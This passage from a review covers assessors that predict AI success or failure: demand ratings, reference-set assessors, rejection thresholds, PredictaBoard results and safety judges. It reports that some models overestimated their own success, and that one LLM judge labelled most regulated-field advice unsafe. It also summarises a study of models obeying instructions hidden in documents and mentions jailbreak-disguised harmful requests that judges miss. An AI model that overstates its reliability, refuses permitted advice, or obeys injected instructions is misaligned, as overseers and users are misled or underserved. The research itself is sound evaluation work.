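On familiar tasks, a random forest given 19 demand ratings ranked questions as well as LLaMA, a much larger assessor given the full text, and its predictions were better calibrated. The differences widened as the tests became less familiar. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.09 for the forest with demand ratings and by 0.15 for LLaMA, while a forest given embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

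Its results were worst for some of the strongest subjects, with an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o and 0.389 for the largest LLaMA model. Values this far below 0.5 suggest that its predictions were partly reversed. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting on features that no longer apply when the benchmark changes. The test procedure could also contribute if the AUROC pools questions from several held-out benchmarks. Leaving out an easy benchmark makes the remaining training data harder on average, so an assessor with no other information will predict too little success on the easy benchmark and, likewise, too much on a hard one.

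The averages also hide a weakness in the demand ratings. On new benchmarks, the ratings clearly beat the fine-tuned LLaMA at predicting GPT-4o (AUROC 0.826 against 0.740), but only slightly at predicting o1 (0.710 against 0.704) and the largest DeepSeek model in the study (0.703 against 0.696). Both o1 and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, as most leading models now do. The ratings were still much better calibrated for o1 (ECE 0.015 against 0.095), but this does not make up for their mediocre ranking.

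The paper attributes the decline on new benchmarks to training questions that did not cover all combinations of demands and included too few that were hard enough to make the best models fail. It hypothesizes that a broader set of questions could raise performance on new tasks to the level seen on familiar ones. The public question set has not grown yet. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists the same 16,108 questions.

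The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers cleaned the data. They removed about 16% of the original questions that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and then another 12% or so because two grading models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Cleaning the data is sensible because training on wrong labels would make the assessor less accurate. But real users ask many ambiguous questions, and an assessor tested only on clear ones may do worse on them.

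### Describing a new system by its results

Each of these assessors covers a single subject, so a new model needs a new assessor and thousands of new evaluation records. An assessor that covers many models could avoid this if it had a good description of each one. Size was the most useful system feature in the data-wrangling study, but companies often keep their models' size, architecture and training data secret.

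One solution is to describe a model by what it can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* defines a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate ability in natural sciences, for example, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand exceeds the natural-science demand, plot the success rate at each level and fit a falling curve. The curve for Llama-3.1-405B crosses 50% at level 4.3. Adding hundreds of difficult questions to the test would lower the model's average score but barely change this estimate.

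Eighteen such abilities form a profile that someone can compare directly with a question's demands. In the paper's example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is only 2 and the second demand is 4. The comparison both predicts the result and gives a reason for it. However, the paper recommends a trained assessor for accuracy. Estimating a profile also requires running the new model on all 16,108 questions, or on a reduced set of 6,179 that gives nearly the same result.

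Pacchiardi and colleagues need only about 100. Their method starts with a number of older models that have already answered a large set of questions. The researchers pick 100 of these questions as a reference set and describe each model by its results on them, a list of ones and zeros such as (1, 0, 0, 1, …). They then train a single assessor on the records of all the older models. It estimates

P(z = 1 | g(m), f(p))

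where z is 1 if the answer is correct, g(m) is the list of results for model m, and f(p) describes the prompt p. To use the assessor on a new model, an operator runs that model on the 100 reference questions, puts its results in place of g(m), and can then get a prediction for any prompt. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to the new prompt.

The prompt description f(p) can be an embedding or a list of similarities between the prompt and each of the reference questions. The list worked better in more cases, and it also makes the method easier to understand. For example, if a prompt closely resembles reference questions 12 and 40, and the new model got both wrong, it will probably get this prompt wrong too.

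Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions. The first was part of HELM-Lite, an existing benchmark, with 4,285 questions and results for 30 models from different companies. The second was KindsOfReasoning, a new collection of 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, which they ran on 14 OpenAI models from text-ada-001 to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. They made the test deliberately hard by evaluating the assessor on models unlike those used to train it. For KindsOfReasoning, they trained the assessor on results from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and used it to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. For HELM-Lite, they used it to predict the results of Claude and Llama models without training it on any model from either family.

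On familiar kinds of question, the shared assessor nearly matched one built specifically for the new model. The specific assessor was always somewhat better, but on KindsOfReasoning it needed the new model's results on 26,270 questions, while the shared assessor needed them on only 100. The shared assessor also generally matched or beat two simpler methods, one using only the new model's 100 results and the other using only the pooled records of the old models, so both kinds of information were useful.

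Random sets of reference questions did about as well as carefully chosen ones, although the researchers had expected careful selection to help. They tried six selection methods, each applying one of two statistical techniques to the question text, earlier models' results, or difficulty estimates to find a varied or representative set. Across the nine ways of splitting the data, plain random selection had the best validation results three times, and taking the best of 20 random sets had them once. Random sets can still do badly. When arithmetic questions appeared only in the test data, an assessor with a random reference set had an AUROC below 0.4 in at least one case.

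Performance also generally fell on other unfamiliar kinds of question. No method was consistently best, and on four of the seven such splits at least one of the two simpler methods beat the shared assessor. On some splits even the specific assessor did poorly, despite having thousands of results from the model it was assessing. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict, partly because their outputs are random.

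Randomness is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of it, and random outputs should make familiar questions hard to predict too. The features seem a more likely cause, since demand ratings held up much better than embeddings when the later study left out whole benchmarks. But the two studies used different questions, models and embeddings, so this comparison is only suggestive. Neither study combined demand ratings with a small reference set, which would be an obvious next step.

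All of this concerns correct and incorrect answers. Unsafe outputs pose an additional problem for a reference set because they can be rare. If a new model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 random reference prompts will produce no harmful responses, and its description would be identical to that of a safe model. A useful reference set would have to consist of prompts that have often drawn harmful responses from earlier models, so the choice of prompts could matter much more for safety than the choice of questions did here.

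### Choosing the score to predict

An assessor's developers also have to decide which score it should learn to predict. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that the score developers care about is not always the best choice.

They use the example of a model that estimates how much energy a household will consume each day. The company wants to know when the model's squared error will be large, so that it can avoid giving bad advice. It could train an assessor to predict the squared error directly. Or it could train the assessor on a different measure of error and convert the predictions to squared errors afterwards. One candidate is the logistic error,

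L = | 2 / (1 + exp(−B·e)) − 1 |, with B = ln 3 / (average absolute error)

where e is the difference between the estimate and the true value. An error of average size gives L = 0.5, and very large errors give values close to 1. Suppose the average error is 10 units. An error of 100 then has 100 times the squared error of an average day but only twice the logistic error. A few freak days, such as a party or a power cut, can therefore dominate an assessor's training if it learns from squared errors, even though nothing in its input could have predicted them.

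The researchers tested the idea on ten datasets where models predict a number and ten where they choose a category. Each dataset had up to 255 versions of tree-based models as subjects. They compared assessors by how well each ranked cases from small errors to large ones. One common type of assessor ranked squared errors better when it learned to predict logistic error than when it learned to predict squared error. Learning logistic error had a net score of 8 out of a possible 10 (datasets won minus datasets lost).

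Measures that kept the direction of the error did much worse, although they contain more information. Training on the signed squared error to predict the ordinary squared error gave a net score of −9, probably because opposite errors cancel. If a model is equally likely to be 10 units too high or 10 too low, the best prediction of its signed error is zero. This converts to a squared error of zero, although the true value is always 100.

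No single type of measure was best for every problem. For models that choose a category, the logarithmic score was the most useful one to train on. It gives extra weight to confident mistakes, whereas the logistic error reduces the weight of large errors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on how the subjects' errors are distributed, so developers would have to test the options on their own data.

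An assessor that ranks households better can also badly underestimate their squared errors. If errors of 10 and 100 are equally likely for a household, the average squared error is 5,050. An assessor that has learned the logistic error perfectly would predict 0.75, the average of 0.5 and 1, which converts back to a squared error of only about 314. The study's ranking measure would not show this underestimate, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Rare large failures are often the most important ones for safety, so developers would need to recalibrate such predictions before setting a threshold.

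None of the subjects in this study was a language model. Converting the score also does nothing when the outcome is either correct or incorrect, since it only relabels the two values. It could matter for graded scores, such as the severity of a harmful response or the toxicity of a text. For a score with several components, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest predicting each component separately and combining the predictions. This might make a toxicity score that mixes insults and threats easier to predict, and the separate predictions would also show which of the two to expect.

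### Shortcuts and interpretable features

An assessor can predict well for reasons that have little to do with a prompt's difficulty. The simplest shortcut is to recognise which benchmark a question comes from. If a subject fails most questions in a chemistry benchmark, an assessor can learn that long strings of chemical notation predict failure. It will then give chemistry questions a lower chance of success than easier kinds, which raises its AUROC even though it cannot tell a hard chemistry question from an easy one. It will also give a low chance of success to an easy chemistry question from a new source.

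KindsOfReasoning contains an especially clear shortcut for assessors. In two of its datasets, the source had replaced the correct option with "none is correct", which was therefore always the right answer. A subject's results on these datasets depend heavily on whether it tends to choose such an option, and an assessor could identify the questions by that phrase. The two datasets make up only about 5% of the collection, and the paper doesn't examine whether its assessors used the phrase, but the shortcut would be useless on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

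Richer features can make the problem worse, because they give an assessor more ways to identify a question's source. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that OpenAI's embeddings, which were usually best on familiar questions, often did worse than the simpler Word2vec on unfamiliar ones. They had also chosen their assessors using questions similar to the training data, which can favor those that rely on shortcuts. They suggest instead using questions of a different kind from both the training and the test questions. Holding out whole benchmarks, or testing on a separate collection as *PredictaBoard* does, at least reveals the problem.

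Demand ratings remove much of the information that identifies a benchmark. The assessor cannot distinguish two questions with the same 19 ratings, even if one comes from a law exam and the other from a puzzle book. This probably explains much of why the ratings did better on new benchmarks. Some information about the source remains, however, because unguessability, for instance, shows whether a question is multiple-choice and how many options it has. This legitimately helps predict whether an answer will be right, but a lucky guess on a medical question does not show that the next answer will be reliable. According to the paper, atypicality, volume and unguessability probably account for an important share of the assessor's predictions, so a high AUROC alone does not prove that the assessor has captured what a model knows.

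People can also misread an assessor whose inputs are readable. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, point out that even in a simple model such as logistic regression, the weight on each feature depends on the mix of test questions, so changing the mix changes the weights even when the subject stays the same. More flexible assessors can learn implausible patterns, such as that a system succeeds when a demand is low or high but fails in between.

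Tešić and colleagues compared assessors with measurement layouts, statistical models in which researchers specify in advance how abilities and demands combine. Their subjects were 26 entries in a contest for AI agents that have to cooperate in simulated environments, and the features recorded whether a scenario called for abilities such as reciprocity or forgiveness. In their layout, the expected score is a product

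Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

where λⱼ is the agent's ability on demand j if the scenario has that demand, and a general base rate if it doesn't. Because the terms are multiplied, an agent that is good at forgiveness cannot use it to make up for a lack of reciprocity. An ordinary assessor has no such restriction and could learn that it can.

For most entries, both approaches beat a prediction based on the average score. The layouts also showed that the higher-scoring entries had especially high base rates, meaning they did well where little cooperation was needed, while some weaker entries seemed better at following conventions and reciprocating. Neither an average score nor an accurate prediction without an explanation would have shown this pattern, which fits the organisers' report that the winner had used a hand-written strategy for particular environments.

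For several entries, though, neither approach predicted well, which suggests that the list of demands left out something important. Three of the demands (time pressure, ostracism and the need to choose a partner) also occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could determine which of them made an agent fail. Even the successful predictions may look better than they should, because the researchers split the data by blocks of games and not by scenario. Most scenarios would therefore have contributed to both the training and the test data, a weakness that inflated results in other failure-prediction studies.

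Demand ratings have a similar gap for safety, because none of the 18 scales measures whether a request is dangerous. Requests for help with a weapon and with a fertiliser could require the same level of chemistry. Predicted success might even mislead someone who used it as a sign of safety, since a model that is more capable of carrying out a harmful request is more dangerous. Whether the model will refuse also matters, and that depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. The paper invites other researchers to add scales for values and propensities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the same co-authors, singles out propensities as a particularly exciting extension for AI safety.

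New scales would also need a rater that will apply them to dangerous prompts. GPT-4o produced no usable rating for 0.9% of the questions in the study, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the text. Losing so few exam questions hardly matters, but dangerous requests would trigger such filters far more often, and the missing ratings would be for the prompts a safety assessor most needs to learn from.

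## Choosing when to trust the subject

Operators usually turn an assessor's predicted probability of success into a decision by setting a threshold. The subject answers any prompt that scores above the threshold, and the operator refuses the rest, sends them to a stronger model or passes them to a person.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with the alternative. Let p be the probability that the subject succeeds, Cₑ the cost of a wrong answer and Cᵣ the cost of keeping the prompt away from the subject. Accepting the prompt costs (1 − p)Cₑ on average, so the operator should accept it when

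p > 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ

This is a version of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and originally applied to classifiers that can leave a case unlabelled. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for rejecting a case is 0.2 times the penalty for a mistake, so the threshold is 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows each case its own rejection penalty, so the threshold can also differ between prompts. If a pharmacist needs a minute for one question and an hour for another, the operator should tolerate more risk before sending the pharmacist the second.

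With several alternatives, the operator compares their expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer about medicines does $50 of damage on average, a stronger model costs $0.50 per question, and a pharmacist costs $10 and is always right. If the chatbot has a 0.35 chance of success, letting it answer costs 0.65 × $50 = $32.50. If the stronger model has a 0.7 chance, using it costs $0.50 + 0.3 × $50 = $15.50, so the operator should ask the pharmacist for $10. If the stronger model's chance were 0.9, its cost would fall to $5.50 and the operator should use it instead. The operator therefore needs a prediction for each model.

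Several recent systems reroute prompts in this way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) chooses which model should answer by applying simple classifiers to a model's activations from before it generates anything. *ReDAct* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by having a smaller model defer to a larger one when the smaller model is uncertain.

A threshold based on costs works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) show the effects of poor calibration in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered language models a series of nine coding jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so a job was worth taking if the chance of success was above 0.5. Each model could do about half of the jobs it saw. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per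 job offered.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices after seeing its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose even though its AUROC, which measures how well it told the jobs apart, did not improve. The models were assessing themselves, but an operator who applied a cost-based threshold to an overconfident assessor would lose money in the same way.

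### Accuracy-rejection curves and the predictably valid region

Because costs are often hard to estimate, an operator may find it easier to name the highest error rate it can tolerate and then work out how many prompts the subject can handle. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) introduced the accuracy-rejection curve for this purpose while comparing programs that diagnose disease from gene activity. The curve plots accuracy on the accepted cases against the share of cases rejected. It starts at the system's ordinary accuracy, with nothing rejected, and by convention ends at 100% accuracy when everything is rejected.

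The following example has ten prompts, sorted by the assessor's prediction. Each row shows what happens if the operator accepts that prompt and all those above it.

| Prediction | Correct? | Rejected | Accepted | Accuracy on accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes (1) | 90% | 10% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 0.90 | yes (1) | 80% | 20% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 0.85 | yes (1) | 70% | 30% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 0.80 | no (0) | 60% | 40% | 3/4 = 75% |
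| 0.70 | yes (1) | 50% | 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.60 | yes (1) | 40% | 60% | 5/6 = 83% |
| 0.50 | no (0) | 30% | 70% | 5/7 = 71% |
| 0.40 | no (0) | 20% | 80% | 5/8 = 63% |
| 0.20 | no (0) | 10% | 90% | 5/9 = 56% |
| 0.10 | no (0) | 0% | 100% | 5/10 = 50% |

The predictably valid region is the largest share of prompts that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate among them within the chosen limit. With a 20% limit, the region here is 60%, because one of the six accepted answers is wrong (17%) and accepting a seventh prompt would raise the error rate to 29%. With a 10% limit, the region is 30%.

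The subject's accuracy limits the size of the region, even with a perfect assessor. A perfect assessor's region covers a share of prompts equal to the subject's accuracy divided by the required accuracy, up to 100%. For the subject above, this gives 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% at the 20% limit and 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% at the 10% limit, or 60% and 50% after rounding down to whole prompts. The example's assessor reaches this maximum at the 20% limit but falls well short of it at the 10% limit.

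One confident mistake, on the prompt with a prediction of 0.80, causes the whole shortfall. The assessor ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in 23 of the 25 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.92. AUROC weights every pair equally, but under a strict error limit the region depends almost entirely on the prompts with the highest predictions, so an assessor with a good AUROC may not give a useful region.

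The region can also look more reliable than it is. The subject answered all three accepted prompts correctly at the 10% limit, but a subject that is wrong a third of the time would do the same in 30% of such tests. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%, an operator would need to see 59 correct answers in a row. Checking for very rare harms would require far more. Under the definition, the best threshold is also chosen after the outcomes are known, whereas an operator has to set it beforehand, using other data.

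The best subject can depend on how many cases are rejected. In one test on synthetic data, Nadeem and colleagues found that a support vector machine was 87% accurate with no rejection and a random forest 85%, but the forest was more accurate when each could reject half the cases. An operator who needs a certain accuracy should choose the subject that reaches it with the fewest rejections, while one who knows how many cases people can review should choose the subject that is most accurate when that many are rejected.

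The area under the curve summarises all the rejection rates in one number, but an accurate subject gets a large area even with a useless assessor. *ReDAct* corrects for this with the prediction rejection ratio,

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

where A is the area for the actual predictions, A_random the area for random rejection and A_ideal the area for rejection in the best possible order. It stops at 50% rejection, because rejecting nearly everything can make the results look artificially good. If one averages the six points from 0% to 50% rejection in the example above, the ratio is 0.84.

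### What PredictaBoard found

PredictaBoard, a benchmark from Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures the region for real models. It covers 41 language models, 38 of them openly available and three of them versions of GPT-4o. The researchers built 12 assessors for each model by combining four ways of representing the prompt with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, which has 11,383 questions. BIG-Bench-Hard provided 5,761 unfamiliar test questions.

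Even on MMLU-Pro, most assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best assessors also scored about 0.15 on a rescaled Brier score, where a perfect assessor scores 1 and one that always predicts the subject's average accuracy scores 0.

The regions were fairly large when the required accuracy was 80%, but they shrank sharply at 90% and were close to zero for every assessor above 95%. The results at 80% were good partly because of the subjects. The best one answered 75% of the questions correctly, so its assessor had to remove only a few mistakes. A perfect assessor would have given this subject a region of 94% at 80% accuracy and 79% at 95% accuracy. The regions therefore shrank at stricter limits mostly because the assessors could not identify mistakes, or because nothing in the prompt revealed them.

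The average results partly reflect the choice of subjects. Many of the 41 models are small, and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a weak model is mostly guessing, its occasional correct answers are luck, which no assessor can predict. Consistent with this, no assessor of a low-accuracy model beat a constant prediction on the rescaled Brier score. Assessors using the richest embeddings did worst on these models, which suggests overfitting, but did best on accurate models.

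Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the most surprising cases for the best pair at 80% accuracy, a version of GPT-4o with a logistic regression assessor. The five wrong answers with the highest predicted chance of success were to short questions, many of which looked easy. The five correct answers with the lowest predicted chance were to very long questions, many about law or engineering. The assessor gave a 0.35 chance of success on one of these, a legal problem about a Detroit shop owner who took his cash to Canada. The researchers conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and attribute the surprises to the subject. Ten examples are too few to confirm this, but they show how an assessor can go wrong if it relies on length as a sign of difficulty.

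On BIG-Bench-Hard, the regions were even smaller, calibration was worse, and different pairs performed best. Results from the 38 models tested on both benchmarks show that choosing an assessor by its performance on familiar questions is risky if it will be used on unfamiliar ones.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous, meaning that similar cases have often gone wrong, and rejecting it because it is novel, meaning that the training data contained nothing like it. Logistic regression and similar models learn how features relate to outcomes, but usually not how common the features are. An assessor of this kind can give a strange prompt a 0.95 chance of success without any sign that the prompt is unlike its training data. An operator can add a separate novelty detector and reject strange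 prompts whatever the assessor predicts, but this will also reject new prompts that the subject could have handled.

### Results on newer models

PredictaBoard's strongest subjects are now far behind the best models. Later studies test much more capable models but mainly report AUROC and calibration, so it isn't clear how large the predictably valid region would be for today's models.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted whether coding agents would complete difficult software tasks. An agent in their study consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and instructions. The predicted chance of success is

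P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

where θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ that of the scaffold, and βⱼ the difficulty of task j, which the researchers predict from a description of the task. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. This table shows the AUROC on new tasks from familiar benchmarks. The baseline uses only the agent's average success rate.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Model's ratings of the problem statement | Ratings and embeddings, including the solution |
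|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 |

The figures in the last column look much better than PredictaBoard's, but they use the reference solution, which is available to benchmark designers but not to an operator with an unsolved problem. With the problem statement alone, the gain over the baseline was at most 0.07, and on GSO there was none. The baseline is well above 0.5 because the test pools strong and weak agents. The formula also ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent, so it can't represent a task that is unusually hard for a particular agent. On benchmarks left out of training, the best AUROC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, against baselines of 0.571 and 0.637.

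Other evidence suggests that differences between models matter. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that a model's activations contain a model-specific measure of difficulty that differs systematically from human judgments.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested 15, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of agent tasks. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task, so the results concern self-assessment, not a separate assessor. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but they were not always easier to trust selectively. Their ability to distinguish successes from failures had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but not on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

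### Errors that no assessor can predict

The predictably valid region depends on a particular set of test prompts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a more general version, the validity envelope, over all the conditions in which people might use a system. It is the largest part of those conditions that satisfies two requirements:

average predicted validity ≥ ω, and average prediction loss ≤ σ

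Here ω is the required success rate, and σ (a number in this formula) limits how wrong the predictions can be, for instance as measured by the Brier score. The second requirement excludes prompts whose predicted validity is high only because the predictor is overconfident. Suppose ω is 0.9 and σ is 0.1, and a predictor gives every prompt a success probability of 1, but the subject succeeds on only 80% of them. The predicted validity is high enough, but the Brier score is 0.2, so these prompts don't qualify.

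Both requirements are averages, so they can hide failures concentrated in one kind of prompt. A medical chatbot could meet a 5% error limit overall while getting most questions about drug interactions wrong, if those questions were rare. The predictably valid region has the same weakness. An operator worried about a particular kind of prompt should measure its error rate separately.

Better predictors can enlarge the envelope, but there is a limit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor of a given type can achieve within a given budget of data, computing power and other resources. If a self-driving car's failures depend on both fog and winding roads, they will look partly random to a predictor that has information only about the road. Giving the predictor a measure of fog removes some of this uncertainty, and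 the part it removes is called reducible, or epistemic.

Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty remains even when the predictor knows everything relevant. This is why even the best prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.21 when the subject has a 0.7 chance of success:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

In general the minimum is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. If the subject had a 0.7 chance of success on every prompt, a perfect assessor would predict 0.7 for all of them, and no threshold could bring the expected error rate below 30%. An assessor can be useful only when the chance of success varies between prompts.

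Repeated runs give an idea of how much irreducible uncertainty there is. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and measured the consistency of the outcomes as C = (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A value of 1 means that the agent always succeeds or always fails on the task. The smallest possible Brier score for a predictor that sees only the task follows directly, since p(1 − p) = (1 − C)/4. For p = 0.7, C is 0.16 and the minimum is again 0.21. (With only five runs, this formula underestimates the minimum by about a fifth on average.)

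Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. An assessor that has only the task description cannot predict which run will fail, however much data it learns from.

Mistakes in the answer key can also look like unpredictable failures. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' confidence matched their results much better on those 26 tasks than on the full set. If even a few percent of a benchmark's answers are wrong, those errors alone may make the region at 95% required accuracy small.

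Predicting whether an agent is safe also has a theoretical limit. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent that combines a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class. They also show that agents that are provably safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof rules out a perfect rejection rule for all agents, but an assessor only offers probabilities, which could still be useful for ordinary requests.

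### A predictable weak system or an erratic strong one

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a weaker system can be safer than a stronger one if its failures are easier to anticipate. In their example, one self-driving system always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other is better overall but fails at random, so its driver never knows when to take over. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly compares Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, two entries in a contest for simulated agents. Sparklemotion was more accurate but much less predictable. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation and nuclear engineers also prefer expected failures to rare, unexpected ones.

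Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 trips take place at night. The predictable car fails on 60 of the night trips and never by day, while the erratic car fails on 20 trips spread evenly over day and night. If a person drives on every night trip, the predictable car never fails and the erratic one still fails on about 16 trips. If nobody takes over, the predictable car fails three times as often as the erratic one. The predictable car also loses its advantage if its pattern of failures changes, for example if it starts missing pedestrians in daytime fog.

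The choice between the cars also depends on the required standard. If regulators allowed failures on 2% of trips, the erratic car could make every trip, while the predictable one would still need a human driver on most nights. Predictability is most valuable when neither system is good enough by itself and a person or a more reliable system can take over. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish assistance from automation. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

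PredictaBoard offers little evidence that users have to give up accuracy to get predictability. In all of its best subject-assessor pairs, the subject was in the most accurate quarter of the models, and only accurate models had assessors with a high AUROC. Among the accurate, predictable models, however, higher accuracy tended to go with lower AUROC. Users may therefore have to trade some accuracy for predictability when choosing among the strongest models, but a weak model is rarely worth choosing for its predictability.

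### Over-reliance on assessors

People may be less attentive once a system has an assessor, a problem that Pacchiardi and colleagues call automation bias. They say designers should account for it and educate users, and they judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. That judgment is doubtful for assessors as weak as most of theirs.

If users stop checking the answers an assessor doesn't flag, the assessor has to catch at least as many mistakes as they did to avoid making the system less safe. Suppose a subject gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and users who check every answer catch half of the mistakes, leaving five. An assessor now flags 20 prompts, and experts correct any mistakes among them. If the flagged prompts include six of the ten mistakes, four remain, so the system is safer even if users stop checking everything else. If they include only three, seven remain, and users who stop checking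 are worse off than they were without an assessor. Flagging 20 prompts at random would catch two mistakes on average, so an assessor that is only slightly better than guessing could easily do harm.

The remaining mistakes may also be especially hard to notice. The highest-rated wrong answers in PredictaBoard were mostly to questions that looked easy, and the assessor's approval would give users another reason not to check them. Educating users may not solve this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier experiments in which human ratings of a question's difficulty predicted language model failures well, but people made poor use of difficulty when trying to spot wrong answers.

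The opposite mistake is under-reliance. An assessor that is too pessimistic sends people many correct answers to check, which wastes their time and may lead them to ignore its warnings. Organisations can also misuse predictions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organisations could use a good score to justify deploying a system too early.

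A practical safeguard is for people to check a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing the assessor's predictions. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten mistakes, so the operator would probably notice if the error rate doubled. This works only for answers the reviewers can judge.

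## Predicting unsafe responses

The assessors described so far predict whether an answer will be correct. Safety scores are harder to obtain than exam marks, partly because whether a response counts as harmful depends on a policy. Safety training adds another difficulty, because a model can respond safely to most dangerous prompts by refusing them.

### Safety labels and judge error

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that two medicines are safe to take together but doesn't suggest asking a pharmacist. One company's policy might allow this response, while another's might ban all personal medical advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of disagreement between six language models used as judges. The judges were fairly close on 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm.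 They disagreed more about 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of these unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. An assessor trained on Haiku's labels would predict a violation for almost any financial question, while one trained on another judge's labels for the same responses might predict none.

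Judges also make plain mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses from four open models to harmful requests, many of which were disguised to get past the models' safety training. Four specialised safety judges averaged less than 60% accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would give 50%. One judge's AUROC on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the type of attack. Combining judges helped little, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

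These cases were unusually hard because, to save effort, the researchers had people rate only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. That first judge also did badly, since people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless. (The paper prints 78% next to the harmful count, but its counts show that 78% is the harmless share.) The raters looked for compliance rather than real danger, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

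False alarms become more likely when researchers sample many responses to a prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

Unsafe responses that judges miss can mislead an assessor even more. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven safety judges with reference labels based on a written policy. Three experts had checked samples of these labels. The judges caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe responses to one kind of rewritten query, and between 1.3% and 26.4% for another. An assessor trained on the judges' labels could therefore learn that the subject is safe on these two kinds of query, which drew unsafe responses most often.

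Small details in a judge's instructions can also affect its results. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would obey instructions hidden in a document they were asked to summarise. Without added protection, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to obey 18% of the hidden instructions in one round. The researchers then noticed that the judge had counted summaries that merely mentioned an instruction as obeying it. With a corrected judge and new documents, the model obeyed none.

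### Prompt risk and subject risk

A prompt classifier, like the prompt filters described earlier, scores a request the same way whichever model will answer it. The risk of a harmful response does depend on the model. If refusals are always harmless, that risk is a product:

P(harmful response | π, μ) = P(no refusal | π, μ) × P(harmful | no refusal, π, μ)

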